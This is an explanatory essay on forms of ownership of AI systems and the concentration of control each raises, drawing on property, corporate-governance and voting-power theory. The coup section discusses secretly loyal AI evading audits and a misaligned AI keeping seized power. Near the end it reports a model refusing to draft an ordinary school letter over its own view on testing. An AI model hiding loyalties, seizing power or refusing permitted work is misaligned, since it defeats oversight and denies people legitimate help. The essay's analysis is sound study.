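# Forms of ownership of AI systems and the centralisation risks each raises

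## What it means to own an AI system

An AI system is software, today usually built around a machine-learned model, that answers questions, makes recommendations or acts on someone's behalf. It may be owned by one person, by a group such as a company, a state or a cooperative, or by so many independent parties that no small group of them can direct it. Who owns a system matters for AI governance because a capable system gives whoever decides what it does power over people who have no say. One popular proposal for keeping that power dispersed is to let every person have their own AI. Judging this proposal requires knowing what each person would actually have, since "an AI of one's own" can mean anything from a login that can be revoked to a machine at home that nobody else can access.

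Title to an AI system is the legal claim to it, and control is the practical ability to decide what it does, to change it, or to switch it off. A person can easily have one without the other. A thief who has copied a model controls that copy without any legal claim to it. A pensioner whose fund holds shares in an AI developer has a small, indirect share of the title but no control.

### A bundle of rights

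Legal scholars often treat ownership as a bundle of rights that can go to different people. The best-known list of the bundle's contents is in Tony Honoré's 1961 essay "Ownership". Lecture notes on the Ames Foundation's website define the first five items. The right to possess is exclusive physical control. The right to use is an exclusive and open-ended capacity to use the thing personally. The right to manage is the power to decide who else may use it and how. The fourth and fifth items are the right to the income and the right to the capital, which includes consuming, wasting or destroying the thing.

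All five rights apply to AI. Possession means having the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) on hardware one controls. Use means giving the system tasks. Management means deciding who gets an account, which requests the system refuses and which version runs. Income means subscription fees or revenue from an agent's work. Whoever holds the capital can permanently retire the model. Someone who pays monthly for a chatbot has a weak right to use it, since that right is neither exclusive nor open-ended, and has none of the other four rights.

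Honoré's full list has eleven items, including burdens such as the duty not to use the thing harmfully. An AI system can have so many owners that nobody in particular bears this duty. AI also calls for a right to inspect, which ordinary property hardly needs. Whoever possesses a house can walk round it, but a person can talk to a hosted model for years without seeing its weights or the standing instructions its provider has given it.

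A second list, from *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992), fits AI rather better because it was drawn up for resources that many people use at once. The paper studies fisheries and distinguishes five rights.

| Right | In a fishery | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Enter the fishing ground | Reach the system, for example through an account |
| Withdrawal | Take fish | Obtain answers or finished work |
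| Management | Regulate how people fish and improve the ground | Set the rules of use, retrain or update the model |
| Exclusion | Decide who may enter | Grant and close accounts, keep the weights secret |
| Alienation | Sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion | Sell the model, or the power to govern it |

In fisheries people often hold these rights cumulatively, so Schlager and Ostrom ranked the holders by how many rights they have. An authorised user has only access and withdrawal. A claimant can also manage, a proprietor can also exclude, and an owner can also sell. The most important step is from authorised user to claimant, because claimants and those ranked above them help decide what the rights will be instead of only exercising them.

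Their examples have close parallels in AI. Alaskan salmon fishers can freely sell their permits but are still authorised users, because a legislature and a commission make the rules. A customer with resellable AI credits would be in the same position, owning the credits but having no say over the model. The net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, agree among themselves where each crew may set its nets but cannot keep newcomers out, which makes them claimants. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published for others to run, under a licence) is in a similar position, because they can modify their copy within the licence but cannot stop others from having one. Newfoundland's cod-trap communities decide who may enter the lottery for berths but cannot sell that power, which makes them proprietors. A cooperative would be one too if its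 statutes let it govern a model but not sell it. A developer that keeps its weights to itself usually holds every right on the ladder.

Schlager and Ostrom found that full owners are not the only people who look after a resource. Proprietors often have enough incentive to make long-term investments, and even claimants manage their fishing grounds more than you would expect from a simple split between owners and non-owners. So a person or a cooperative could have a real stake in an AI system without the right to sell it. It is much harder to see how they could have a real stake without any part in managing it.

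### Layers with different owners

In practice, an AI system is a stack of layers, each of which can have a different owner. For example, a freelance translator might have an agent, an AI system that acts for her by answering clients, booking her travel and paying her bills.

The chips are the bottom layer and probably belong to a cloud company, which can stop the machines or raise its prices. The weights run on the chips and belong to a developer. When the developer replaces them with a new version, the translator's agent may behave differently the next morning without her having touched it. The next layer is the running agent, with the instructions she wrote, the tools it can use and the permissions she gave it. If she owns an agent in any everyday sense, she owns this layer. The agent also has a memory, perhaps two years of correspondence and preferences. If the memory sits on the provider's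 servers in a form that no rival product can read, she may have a good legal claim to it and still be unable to switch to another provider. Separately, shareholders own the developer and elect the people who run it. She could buy a few shares, which would bring her some income but practically no influence on her own agent.

The agent also has to work inside other companies' services. The translator may log in to an airline's site and book a seat herself, but whether she may have her agent do it is a separate question. Zhang and Xu (2026) argue in *Delegation Rights* that this creates a separate right which older categories miss. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use privileges she already has, provided that she can revoke the delegation and that the proxy acts in her name and stays within her own permissions. This right is distinct from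 owning the platform, transferring the account, taking one's data elsewhere, or using the programming interface that the platform offers to developers. A platform that can refuse all agents can therefore veto what the translator does with hers on its service, even though it owns no part of the agent.

Zhang and Xu prefer an arrangement that protects certified agents from the platform's veto and leaves the platform free to refuse the rest. They see reasons to keep some veto, because automated use can overload a service, weaken its fraud detection and expose other people's data, and an agent's maker does not bear all of the harm. But the veto also shields the platform's existing business and discourages people from investing in agents that the platform may later shut out. Their case for the arrangement rests on a formal model with illustrative simulations, which they do not offer as estimates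 of any real dispute. The definition is useful even to readers who reject the arrangement.

### Four forms of ownership

Under sole ownership, one person holds the decision rights over a system that affects many others. Under individual ownership, each person in a population has their own AI system. In group ownership, several parties jointly hold one system and make decisions about it through a board, a vote or a government. In distributed ownership, the rights over one system are spread so widely that no small coalition can direct, change or stop it.

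The phrase "individually owned AI" can describe two very different situations. It could mean a magnate who personally owns the model that screens a country's loan applications, or a country where every adult has an AI assistant. The magnate's case is about as concentrated as ownership can get, while the assistants look like the opposite, but an argument for "individuals rather than governments" owning AI can switch between the two unnoticed. The reasons for wanting everyone to have an assistant (independence, a counterweight to large institutions) don't support the magnate's ownership.

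Individual and distributed ownership are also easy to confuse. If a million people each own an assistant, each can decide what to do with their own, including switching it off, without anyone else's consent. If they jointly own one system, none of them can do anything to it alone, and someone could capture the vote they use to control it, which is a risk that separate owners don't face.

Group and distributed ownership differ in degree, and the number of registered owners does not settle which one applies. A company may have a million shareholders while its founder holds most of the votes. *Making High-Level AI Design Decisions Explicit Using a "Binary Stream" System-Designation Approach* (Mossbridge, 2024) proposed a lenient test, under which an AI system counts as decentralised if at least two independent creators with different incentives own or control it. A joint venture between two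 rival firms passes this test, even though the two firms can do anything with the system if they agree. The condition about incentives is still worth keeping, because two owners who want the same thing and act together should count as one owner for this purpose.

### Counting who decides

A stricter test is to count the fewest parties who together can force a decision, the smallest deciding coalition. The idea comes from blockchains, networks of computers that keep a shared ledger, where it is called the Nakamoto coefficient. Srinivasan and Lee (2017) proposed it in *Quantifying Decentralization* because people constantly praised decentralisation but rarely measured it. Srinivasan's procedure is to list the essential subsystems, count how many entities someone would have to compromise to control each one, and take the smallest count. This weakest-link measure suits AI, where the layers have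 different owners.

Definitions of the threshold vary. The University of Edinburgh's *Consensus Layer* uses the fewest entities that together control more than 50% of the resources. Trail of Bits, a security firm, uses the fewest entities needed to disrupt the system, and the closer that number is to one, the more centralised the system is. The two definitions can give different numbers for the same system. Suppose four parties hold 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of the votes over a jointly owned model, and a change to the model needs two thirds. Then three parties must agree to change it, and two can block a change. If one of the four also runs the only data centre, it alone can stop the model. A system therefore needs three separate counts: the fewest parties that can change it, the fewest that can redirect it and the fewest that can stop it. There is no agreed number at which a coalition stops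 being small, so the boundary of "distributed" will always be imprecise.

The other common measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (or Herfindahl index), comes from competition policy. It is the sum of the squares of each party's percentage share. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) calculates it for the same four shares: 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and one with very many small firms scores close to zero. American agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that.

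The Herfindahl index measures how few and how unequal the shares are, not who can win a vote. If one party holds 51% and forty-nine others hold 1% each, the index is 2,601 + 49 = 2,650, almost the same as for the four parties above. But under simple majority rule the 51% holder decides everything alone, whereas at least two of the four parties must agree. The index is the better guide to wealth and market power, but control is better assessed by counting the coalitions that can win a vote.

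Neither number is more reliable than the list of parties used to calculate it. The blog post *Sybil Defense* (2023) put the Nakamoto coefficients of Bitcoin and Ethereum almost always between two and five, which is already low, but dismissed even those figures because the entities coordinate outside the network. Five owners who agree on every decision in advance act as one. This is a serious objection that no formula can resolve, so someone has to find out whether the parties are independent.

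### Three kinds of concentration

Even with good measures, people can disagree about how concentrated AI is because they are measuring different things. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates three kinds of concentration. Development is concentrated when a few organisations produce most of the leading models. Service provision is concentrated when few firms host models and offer them to users. Development can be concentrated without service provision being concentrated, since a developer could license its model to hundreds of hosts. Control is concentrated when few people direct what AI systems do. It can range from a single president directing every major system to billions of users setting their own tasks, or billions of separate agents pursuing their own aims.

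Barnett judged that development was clearly concentrating, that the evidence of consolidation in provision was moderately strong, and that control looked more diffuse because so many users decide how to apply the technology. He argues that the fear that powerful AIs might all act as one agent and seize power depends on control being concentrated, so it is much less convincing while many different people direct the systems, even if a few firms build and host them all.

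The distinction is sound, but the conclusion relies on a narrow idea of control. In his account, users can set tasks and sometimes fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes). With a hosted model, they can do both only as long as the host allows it. The power to change the model for everyone at once, or to turn it off, is also control. One firm can hold that power, and so decide what the systems will be next year, while a billion people freely choose their own tasks. Agents that share a model may also behave alike without anyone ordering them to.

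### A thousand owners and one supplier

Suppose a thousand people each own one agent, and a single supplier provides and updates the model that every agent runs on. The Herfindahl index, which sums the squares of percentage shares, is 10 for owners (1,000 × 0.1²) and 10,000 for suppliers (100²). Redirecting a majority of the agents by ordinary instructions would take 501 owners acting together, while the supplier can alter all thousand with one update.

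| What the parties hold | Holders | Herfindahl index | Fewest parties with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title to the agents | 1,000 people | 10 | 501 |
| Supply of the model | 1 firm | 10,000 | 1 |
| Supply of the model, if ten firms share it equally | 10 firms | 1,000 | 6 |
| Cloud computing, if those ten firms all rent from one company | 1 firm | 10,000 | 1 |

The arrangement as a whole scores one under the weakest-link rule. It is fair to say both that ownership of AI is widely dispersed and that one company runs all the AI.

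Ten equal suppliers with independent models would bring the index for suppliers down to 1,000, but if they all depended on one cloud company, that company would become the bottleneck. If the owners instead ran one supplier's open weights on their own hardware, that supplier could no longer switch off the copies they already had. All thousand owners would still have the same model with the same flaws, though, and would still depend on the same firm to publish a better one.

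These forms of ownership carry six risks, to different degrees. Whoever controls a system can abuse it by using it against rivals, employees or citizens. A defect in a widely used model can cause a common failure, harming everyone who relies on the model at the same time. A nominal owner who depends on one supplier has no alternative if that supplier changes its prices or terms or cuts off access. Wealth can accumulate when income from AI systems goes mostly to those who already own the most, who then buy more. A faction can capture a jointly owned system by gathering enough shares, seats or tokens to control the vote. When rights over a system are divided among very many owners, nobody may be answerable for the harm it does, because no single owner could have prevented it.

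## Theory: who decides under sole and group ownership

No contract about an AI system can cover everything that might happen to it. A hospital that rents a diagnostic model can settle the price, the hours of service and the handling of patient records, but it cannot list every future change to the model that its doctors would welcome or refuse. Somebody has to decide on the changes the contract leaves out, and economists have built a theory of ownership on the question of who does.

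### Residual control

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties write down, and residual rights, which cover everything else. They define owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it. In their simplest example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies. If the publisher then learns that a second print run would be profitable, and the contract doesn't provide for one, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

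Their "owner" is therefore whoever has residual control, and they deliberately make no distinction between ownership and residual control. In the hospital's case, the owner is the developer. If the contract doesn't cover retraining, the developer decides whether to retrain the model that reads the scans. A contract for a general-purpose system leaves much more uncovered, because nobody can list in advance the tasks people will give the system or the ways it might respond.

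Residual control affects how much people invest before any dispute arises. In Grossman and Hart's model, two firms sign a contract and then each makes investments that are worth more inside the relationship than outside it. Later they negotiate over a decision that they could not have described in the contract. Because negotiation is free in the model, they reach an efficient decision whoever owns the assets. But the owner can refuse to let the other side use the assets if the talks fail, and so gets more of the gain. The other side expects this and invests less.

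Suppose the hospital could create $6 million of value by spending $4 million to reorganise its records and train its staff around the model. If the developer could take half of that value by threatening to withdraw the model, the hospital would spend $4 million to receive $3 million. It would therefore not invest, and the two would miss a joint gain of $2 million.

The hospital could try to fix this by buying the developer, but then the developer's managers would have less reason to invest, because they would lack control. Grossman and Hart point out that an owner can't commit to interfering only when it helps everyone, because residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody could specify beforehand. A magnate who buys an AI developer and promises to leave the model alone except in emergencies has the same problem. He can sign an enforceable ban on particular uses, but a general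 promise of restraint needs a definition of "emergency" that a court could apply.

The theory also explains how a developer's position differs from its staff's. Grossman and Hart compare two kinds of insurance agent, independent and employed, who may do the same work for the same commission. Only the independent agent owns the client list, so only that agent can take the business along when leaving. Engineers at an AI developer resemble the employed agent. They can take their skills elsewhere but not the weights or the chips, so they have influence only while the developer would struggle to replace them.

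### Shareholders who own without deciding

Grossman and Hart mostly write as if the owner were one person with one set of wishes, but large companies rarely have such an owner. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that ownership had separated from control in major American businesses. Cheffins recounts in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle-Means Corporation* that large public companies with this separation later became known by their names.

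A year earlier, Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, had laid out the concepts using the example of a child who has inherited a business and the guardian who runs it. The child has large interests in the business and almost no power over it, while the guardian has the reverse. Means calls the interests ownership and the powers control. For practical purposes, he treats whoever can actually choose the majority of a company's board as having control. He allows for exceptions, such as a bank that chooses no directors but dictates policy to a company deeply in its debt. A cloud provider could control an AI developer in the same way if the developer could not pay for its computing or get it elsewhere.

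The encyclopedia entry *Separation of Ownership and Control* gives the usual explanation for shareholders' loss of control, which is that they face a collective action problem. A shareholder who owns a millionth of an AI developer might believe that its executives are making a $100 million mistake. If she campaigns against it and wins, she recovers only $100 but has paid for the whole campaign. Every other small shareholder has the same incentive not to campaign, so the executives carry on. The loss of control also has a benefit, as the entry notes, because it lets companies make decisions through a hierarchy. A million shareholders could not sensibly vote on, for example, the details of a training run.

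The theory predicts that selling an AI developer's shares to more people, each with a smaller holding, spreads the income but tends to strengthen the executives, because no shareholder has enough at stake to oppose them. A plan to democratise AI by giving every citizen a few shares in the leading developers would tend to have the same effect. The executives are limited by the chance that somebody buys enough shares to replace them, but that buyer would then control the model.

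### Control with a small stake

Founders and financiers have long known how to avoid that limit. Means describes several legal devices for keeping control of a company while owning little of it. In a pyramid, one company holds a majority of a second, which holds a majority of a third. Whoever has just over half of the top company controls the second with little more than a quarter of its capital, the third with an eighth, and so on. The Van Sweringen brothers invested under $20 million of their own and used a pyramid, with large minority holdings at some levels, to control eight major American railways with combined assets of over $2 billion.

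Another device is to sell most of the shares without votes. In 1925 the carmaker Dodge Brothers issued common stock, four fifths of which carried no say in electing directors. The investment bank Dillon Read needed only 250,001 voting shares to control the $130 million company, and had put in less than $2.25 million for them.

Technology founders more often use dual-class shares, which give their own stock extra votes. Suppose a developer has 1,100 shares of equal value. The founder holds 100 of them with ten votes each, and investors hold the other 1,000 with one vote each. Both sides have 1,000 votes. If the founder had held 101 shares and the investors 999, the founder would win every ordinary vote by 1,010 to 999. In general, a founder with a fraction *f* of the equity has a majority when

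10*f* > 1 − *f*, or *f* > 1/11,

which is about 9.1%. With twenty votes per founder share the figure falls to 1/21, or about 4.8%, and if the ordinary shares have no votes at all there is no minimum.

Bebchuk and Kastiel examined the rules of dual-class companies in *The Perils of Small Minority Controllers* (2019). In more than 80% of the companies, the rules would let the controller keep control with less than 10% of the equity, and in more than 30%, with less than 5%. They argue that a controller with a small stake escapes both of the usual checks, because shareholders cannot remove her and she bears hardly any of the cost of her mistakes. The chief executive of a widely held company also has a small stake, but shareholders can remove her. A majority owner cannot be removed, but she bears most of the cost of her own mistakes.

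For example, suppose a decision would destroy $100 million of a developer's value and bring its controller a private benefit worth $20 million. An owner with 60% would lose $60 million to gain $20 million, and would refuse. A founder with 9.1% would lose only $9.1 million, for a net gain of $10.9 million. At an AI developer, the private benefit could be something other than money, such as a model whose answers favour the founder's other companies or political allies.

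Defenders of dual-class shares reply that these shares let talented founders pursue a long-term plan without pressure from the market. That could matter a good deal in AI, where a founder might have to resist investors who want to release a model before anyone has tested it properly. But the shares give the same protection to a founder who wants the early release. And none of these incentives covers damage to outsiders, because even someone who owns 100% of a developer bears only the losses that reach the company.

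### When 49% is worth no more than 1%

When several parties vote, a party's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a party's votes change the outcome. To calculate it, you list every coalition that could win, mark each member whose departure would make it lose, and divide each party's marks by the total. Suppose three parties own an AI developer, with 50%, 49% and 1% of the votes, and a decision needs 51%. Their index scores are 60%, 20% and 20%, so the party with 1% of the votes has as much power as the party with 49%.

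| Coalition | Votes | Result | Members it cannot lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 49% | 99 | Wins | Both |
| 50% and 1% | 51 | Wins | Both |
| 49% and 1% | 50 | Loses | – |
| All three | 100 | Wins | Only the 50% holder |

The largest holder has three of the five marks and each of the others has one, so the index gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. A state that bought 49% of this developer would receive 49 times as much of the income as the smallest holder but have the same voting power. Neither of them can pass anything without the largest holder, which needs the support of only one of them.

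The index treats all coalitions as equally likely, though among real owners they seldom are. It also assumes that everyone votes. If the rule were a majority of the votes cast and the 1% holder did not vote, the 50% holder would win alone by 50 to 49.

Low turnout matters more in companies with many small shareholders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholder Voting Power* (2026) reports that retail investors vote less often than institutions, so a large shareholder's share of the votes cast can exceed her share of the stock. It concludes that owning a third of the stock, the threshold in Delaware's rule on controlling shareholders, is not a reliable sign of who controls the vote. A guest on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance puts effective control at perhaps 30%. That is plausible. If one person holds 30% and three fifths of the remaining shares vote, she has 30 of every 72 votes cast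 and needs only about one in seven of the others for a majority.

The number of shareholders is a poor guide to the smallest coalition that can decide a vote. Identifying that coalition requires knowing the voting rules and the likely turnout. Even then, the calculation only covers who controls the board, not whether the directors understand what the engineers are building.

### When the owners want different things

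A group with real voting power must then reach agreement. In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, the legal scholar Hansmann (2006) argues that the difficulty of doing so largely determines who owns what. He defines a firm's owners as the people who have both the formal right to control it and the right to its net earnings. Under this definition, "separation of ownership from control" is an oxymoron. His disagreement with Means is mostly about words, because he accepts that scattered shareholders may use their formal rights so weakly that management in effect appoints itself.

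Collective decisions have two drawbacks in his account. Owners spend time and effort informing themselves, arguing, and making and breaking coalitions. They may also reach bad decisions, for instance because a majority vote reflects the median owner's preference regardless of how strongly the others feel. Suppose five equal owners vote on releasing a model. Three would each gain $1 million and two would each lose $10 million. The release passes three to two, and the group is $17 million worse off. Decisions can also favour whoever is better informed or sets the agenda, probably the technical leadership at an AI developer.

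Both costs grow as the owners' interests diverge. Hansmann infers this from the kinds of firms that exist. Two or three partners with different interests often manage to share a business, presumably because they can negotiate. Owners in large groups nearly always have similar interests. Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle a single type of crop, although handling several would spread their risks. Some leading law firms used to divide profits among partners strictly by age, apparently to avoid quarrels over who deserved more, even though this removed any financial reward for working harder.

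This theory predicts that few large AI developers will be owned jointly by investors, staff, users and a government, and that the owners of any that are will quarrel and fall back on crude rules, such as giving everyone an equal share of computing time. It also predicts that a developer whose many owners all want a return on capital will be much easier to run. But those owners agree easily partly because they leave other people's interests out of their decisions, to those people's disadvantage.

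Hansmann also explains why some customers do become owners. Bank of America created the Visa card system and licensed it to other banks, which came to fear that Bank of America would exploit them once they had built their business around the card. Their resistance limited Visa's growth, and Bank of America sold them the system. Companies that build their products on one AI model are locked in the same way, which gives them a similar reason to buy out the supplier together. But Visa's customers were all banks, whereas a general-purpose model may serve hospitals, schools and armies. A cooperative that runs one specialised model for one profession looks more feasible.

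A cooperative whose members can all use a powerful model would have trouble disciplining them. Hansmann observes that franchisees often own their franchisor jointly in hardware and groceries but rarely in fast food, where one dirty restaurant harms the whole brand and the franchisor must be ready to expel franchisees. Co-owners find it hard to expel one another. The cooperative would need to cut off a member who misuses the model, and it may be slow to do so.

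A nonprofit avoids conflicts among owners because it has none in Hansmann's sense. The people who control it may not distribute its earnings to themselves, which weakens their motive to exploit customers or donors. They still have residual control, and Hansmann suggests that pride, professionalism and identification with the organisation's goals guide them in place of profit. At an AI developer, only those motives would keep the board conscientious and stop it from exercising control for its own enjoyment.

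*When Should Control Be Shared?* disputes much of this. It accepts that diverse interests lead to deadlock but denies that this cost explains why a single group usually owns the firm, since the same logic would seem to apply to all control rights. It also rejects the conclusion that control should never be shared, which Grossman and Hart reached, as did later work by Hart and Moore. Hansmann admits that systematic evidence on mixed ownership is lacking and that he can't tell which of his two costs matters more.

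Hansmann asks which arrangement is cheapest for a firm and the people who deal with it. Someone worried about abuse may instead value disagreement among owners, because it can prevent them from using a model against their rivals. But disagreement would be dangerous if the model were already doing harm and had to be stopped. Joint owners could require many votes to change a system's purpose and very few to pause it, though one of them might then use the pause as a threat.

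### One person with a workforce of machines

Under sole ownership there are no co-owners to quarrel with. What has historically restrained powerful individuals is that they could do little alone, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI may remove this restraint. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. People who seized or kept power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and ordinary staff.
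2. Those people can refuse, and leaders who expect a refusal attempt less.
3. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work, so that their refusal no longer matters.
4. The AI need not refuse in their place, because someone can build it to be loyal to one person, openly or in secret.
5. If a small group also has exclusive access to the best systems, nobody else has comparable means to resist.
6. A few people, or even one, could then take over a state.

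History gives decent support to the claim that taking or holding power requires other people's cooperation. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. But many dictators have secured the cooperation they needed with salaries and fear, and a coup requires only a few willing units if everyone else stays passive. So AI would remove a check that was already unreliable.

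The step from human to machine labour is the most speculative. Software can write code, read intercepted messages and draft orders, but occupying a ministry takes soldiers or robots. Nearly complete automation might give the remaining workers more power. If machines do 95% of the work and the last 5% is essential, the workers who do it can stop everything, unless the leader can easily replace them. But this check can weaken without anyone plotting, because a government that automates its offices to save money dismisses many of the people who might one day have refused an order.

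An AI system's loyalty depends partly on its design. Developers can train it to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, which would restore a check that human staff used to provide. But whoever has residual control can usually train the refusal out again. A secret loyalty is harder to arrange because it must escape detection by colleagues, auditors and tests, but this becomes easier as AI takes over the engineering and fewer people read the work closely.

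The risk from exclusive access depends on competition. If several developers have systems of about equal strength, no single one can overwhelm the rest, and a court or an army could use a rival's system to defend itself. This protection disappears if one developer gets far enough ahead, and it does little good if the institutions that need the rival systems have no access to them.

In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that anyone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust it and can't easily have humans control it as well. That would make it very easy for a misaligned AI, one with aims of its own, to keep the power for itself. This might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one would add the risk of an AI takeover to that of a human coup.

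The argument describes how a coup could happen, without estimating its probability. It does not depend on legal title, since a head of state or the chief executive of a widely held company could follow the same steps with a system they do not own. Sole ownership makes the steps easier because no co-owner or independent director has a right to know what the system is doing. That right matters even if co-owners rarely win a vote, because a plan that depends on secrecy can fail as soon as one of them reveals it.

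### The case for few holders

The first serious objection to spreading powerful AI widely, as a remedy for concentrated control, is that it makes theft more likely. Model weights are files, and every organisation that holds them is another place to steal them from. If each holder independently has a 2% chance of losing its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 2% with one holder, about 6% with three and about 64% with fifty. The 2% is invented, but the chance of theft rises with the number of holders whatever the figure. New holders will also often have weaker security than the first.

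Supervision also gets harder as the number of holders grows. A regulator can place inspectors inside three companies and learn how each one works, but it cannot do this with ten thousand. Three companies can also agree to pause when they find a dangerous fault, and each can check that the others have paused. With many competitors, at least one will usually see an advantage in continuing.

The strongest consideration is misuse. If one person in a million would use a capable system to cause mass death, giving it to a billion people gives it to a thousand such people, and only one may need to succeed. Well-meaning owners with equally capable systems may not be able to prevent this, because releasing a pathogen can be much easier than protecting everyone from it. Publishing the weights also cannot be undone. A company can correct a fault or close an account when it hosts the model itself, but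 it cannot recall copies from other people's machines, where users can remove the safeguards.

The argument for having few developers assumes that someone supervises them. Three developers are easier to inspect than ten thousand, but inspection helps only if the inspector can overrule them, and a developer with enormous wealth and the best AI may be able to resist or hire the inspector. The argument is also stronger against publishing weights than against sharing decisions. A model could be kept in two well-guarded data centres while five independent bodies had to approve any change to its purpose. This would limit the places where thieves could steal the model while still requiring a would-be autocrat to persuade all five bodies.

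The computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, replies that restricting access creates its own danger. He grants that centralising access can seem reasonable because capable systems could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he objects that it lets a handful of private companies decide who may work on the most advanced AI and what research they may do. He cites a policy of the AI developer Anthropic that could silently worsen its product's answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski thinks the problem was the company's assumption that it had the right to make the decision.

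The episode is a small example of residual control, in Grossman and Hart's terms, over other people's work. Customers had no agreement that settled the matter, so the developer decided. Protests changed the outcome, but people could protest only because they found out about the decision.

Konwinski also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe. Medicine, aviation and engineering improved because capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he wants more of the best researchers working on AI's dangers. His argument is persuasive for faults found while the damage is still small, but less so for an engineered pandemic, where the first error could leave no chance to correct it. His other precedent, the internet's open protocols, shows that shared infrastructure can produce whole industries that no single company planned. But a model might itself serve as a weapon, which a protocol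 for connecting computers hardly can.

His remedy is more cautious than his argument for it, since he rejects unconditional openness and proposes a research commons. It would give university and industry scientists the computing power and models to work at the frontier without joining a leading company. Public and philanthropic money would support it, though he doesn't expect it to match the leading companies' budgets. The commons could let outside researchers study dangerous systems under supervision without giving everyone the weights, so it need not conflict with the case for few holders. But it would be a difficult kind of group owner, because universities, companies, donors and governments want different things from AI and, on Hansmann's account, would find it hard to agree on who gets the computing time and what to publish.

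## Theory: how control can concentrate when everyone owns an AI

Konwinski would open the most advanced AI to more researchers, while Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and controls Meta, would open it to everybody. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he proposes that every person should have an agent that works for them around the clock and runs on "superintelligence", meaning AI more capable than humans. He thinks this would make people safer as well as richer, because nobody could dominate a world in which everyone had such help.

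### The case for an AI for everyone

Zuckerberg argues that because people want different things, a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others' and so could never be benevolent to everyone. He would prefer many agents with different owners, competing and keeping one another in check much as institutions do in a democracy. Each agent would pursue its owner's goals rather than Meta's, within legal and safety limits.

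He supports this with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. He expects that if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford better representation. If only one person had superhuman hacking skills, that person could break into almost any computer system. If everyone had those skills, people would use them to find and repair weaknesses, and systems would become more secure.

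These are convincing arguments against a monopoly, but the cybersecurity example doesn't show that equal access is enough. It depends on defenders repairing systems faster than attackers can exploit them, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired system. Zuckerberg seems to accept this, because he wants the people who catch criminals to have more computing power than the criminals, and sometimes better models. He also wants leading developers to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems early. The balance of power he proposes would therefore give the state a lasting advantage over its citizens.

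Billions of people would get a free version of the agent. Those who wanted more computing power would bid for it in a "dynamic auction". Zuckerberg says this would give everyone the lowest possible price and allocate computing power to whatever people collectively value most.

Séb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), gives a more detailed account of how personal agents could strengthen individuals. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase's point that people who harm one another could settle the matter privately if bargaining were cheap. Bargaining is rarely cheap, because the people affected have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier expects agents to do this work for almost nothing. In one of his examples, a factory proposes to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents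 instantly form a coalition and name a price for accepting the increase.

Suppose the extra emissions are worth $300,000 a year to the factory and do $50 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, or $500,000 in all. If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents would gain by paying it a little over $30 each to stop. But if organising the deal costs another $30 a head, it costs more than the harm and doesn't happen. If agents can organise it for ten cents a head, it becomes worthwhile. If the residents have a right to clean air instead, the factory would have to pay more for their consent than the emissions are worth, so the air stays clean and the residents pay nothing.

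So even with free bargaining, somebody must first decide who has which rights. Krier accepts this and calls it a constitutional choice. He also accepts that a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because he needs the cash, that contracts need courts, and that nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen. The AI agents he proposes would supplement the state, which would still limit what they may do.

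Holdouts are a harder problem. If a developer needs every homeowner's consent, any one of them can refuse until offered a very high price. Krier proposes that homeowners enter their minimum prices privately and that software combine these into one offer with a common price. He argues that nobody would then gain by exaggerating. But if the common price has to satisfy everyone, the person with the highest minimum sets it and can gain by raising it. His other safeguard, a recurring tax on whatever price a person claims, deals with this better because people who exaggerate pay more tax.

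The idea also has supporters in the public sector. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) imagines agents that faithfully represent people and cheaply negotiate and verify agreements for them. Such agents could greatly help those who now have no lawyer and no time to organise. But someone has to make the agents, and companies and governments will have their own.

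### Who makes the agents

Two days after Zuckerberg's essay, Brandtzaeg (2026), who studies media innovation at the University of Oslo, replied in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* that equal access to AI agents would not give people equal power. He points out that the companies with the data centres would still decide which models exist, how they behave, what they cost and how far people can personalise them, so personalisation could create an "illusion of decentralization". Similarly, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt write for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that if Meta gives powerful AI to individuals, it may also strengthen its own position.

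In Grossman and Hart's terms, the supplier keeps residual control over whatever the terms of service leave open. Zuckerberg gives an example when he complains that one leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents because its training had led it to treat standardised testing as unethical. He means this as a criticism of other developers, but it also shows that a supplier can build its own views into the agents of millions of people. Meta would have the same ability, whether or not it used it.

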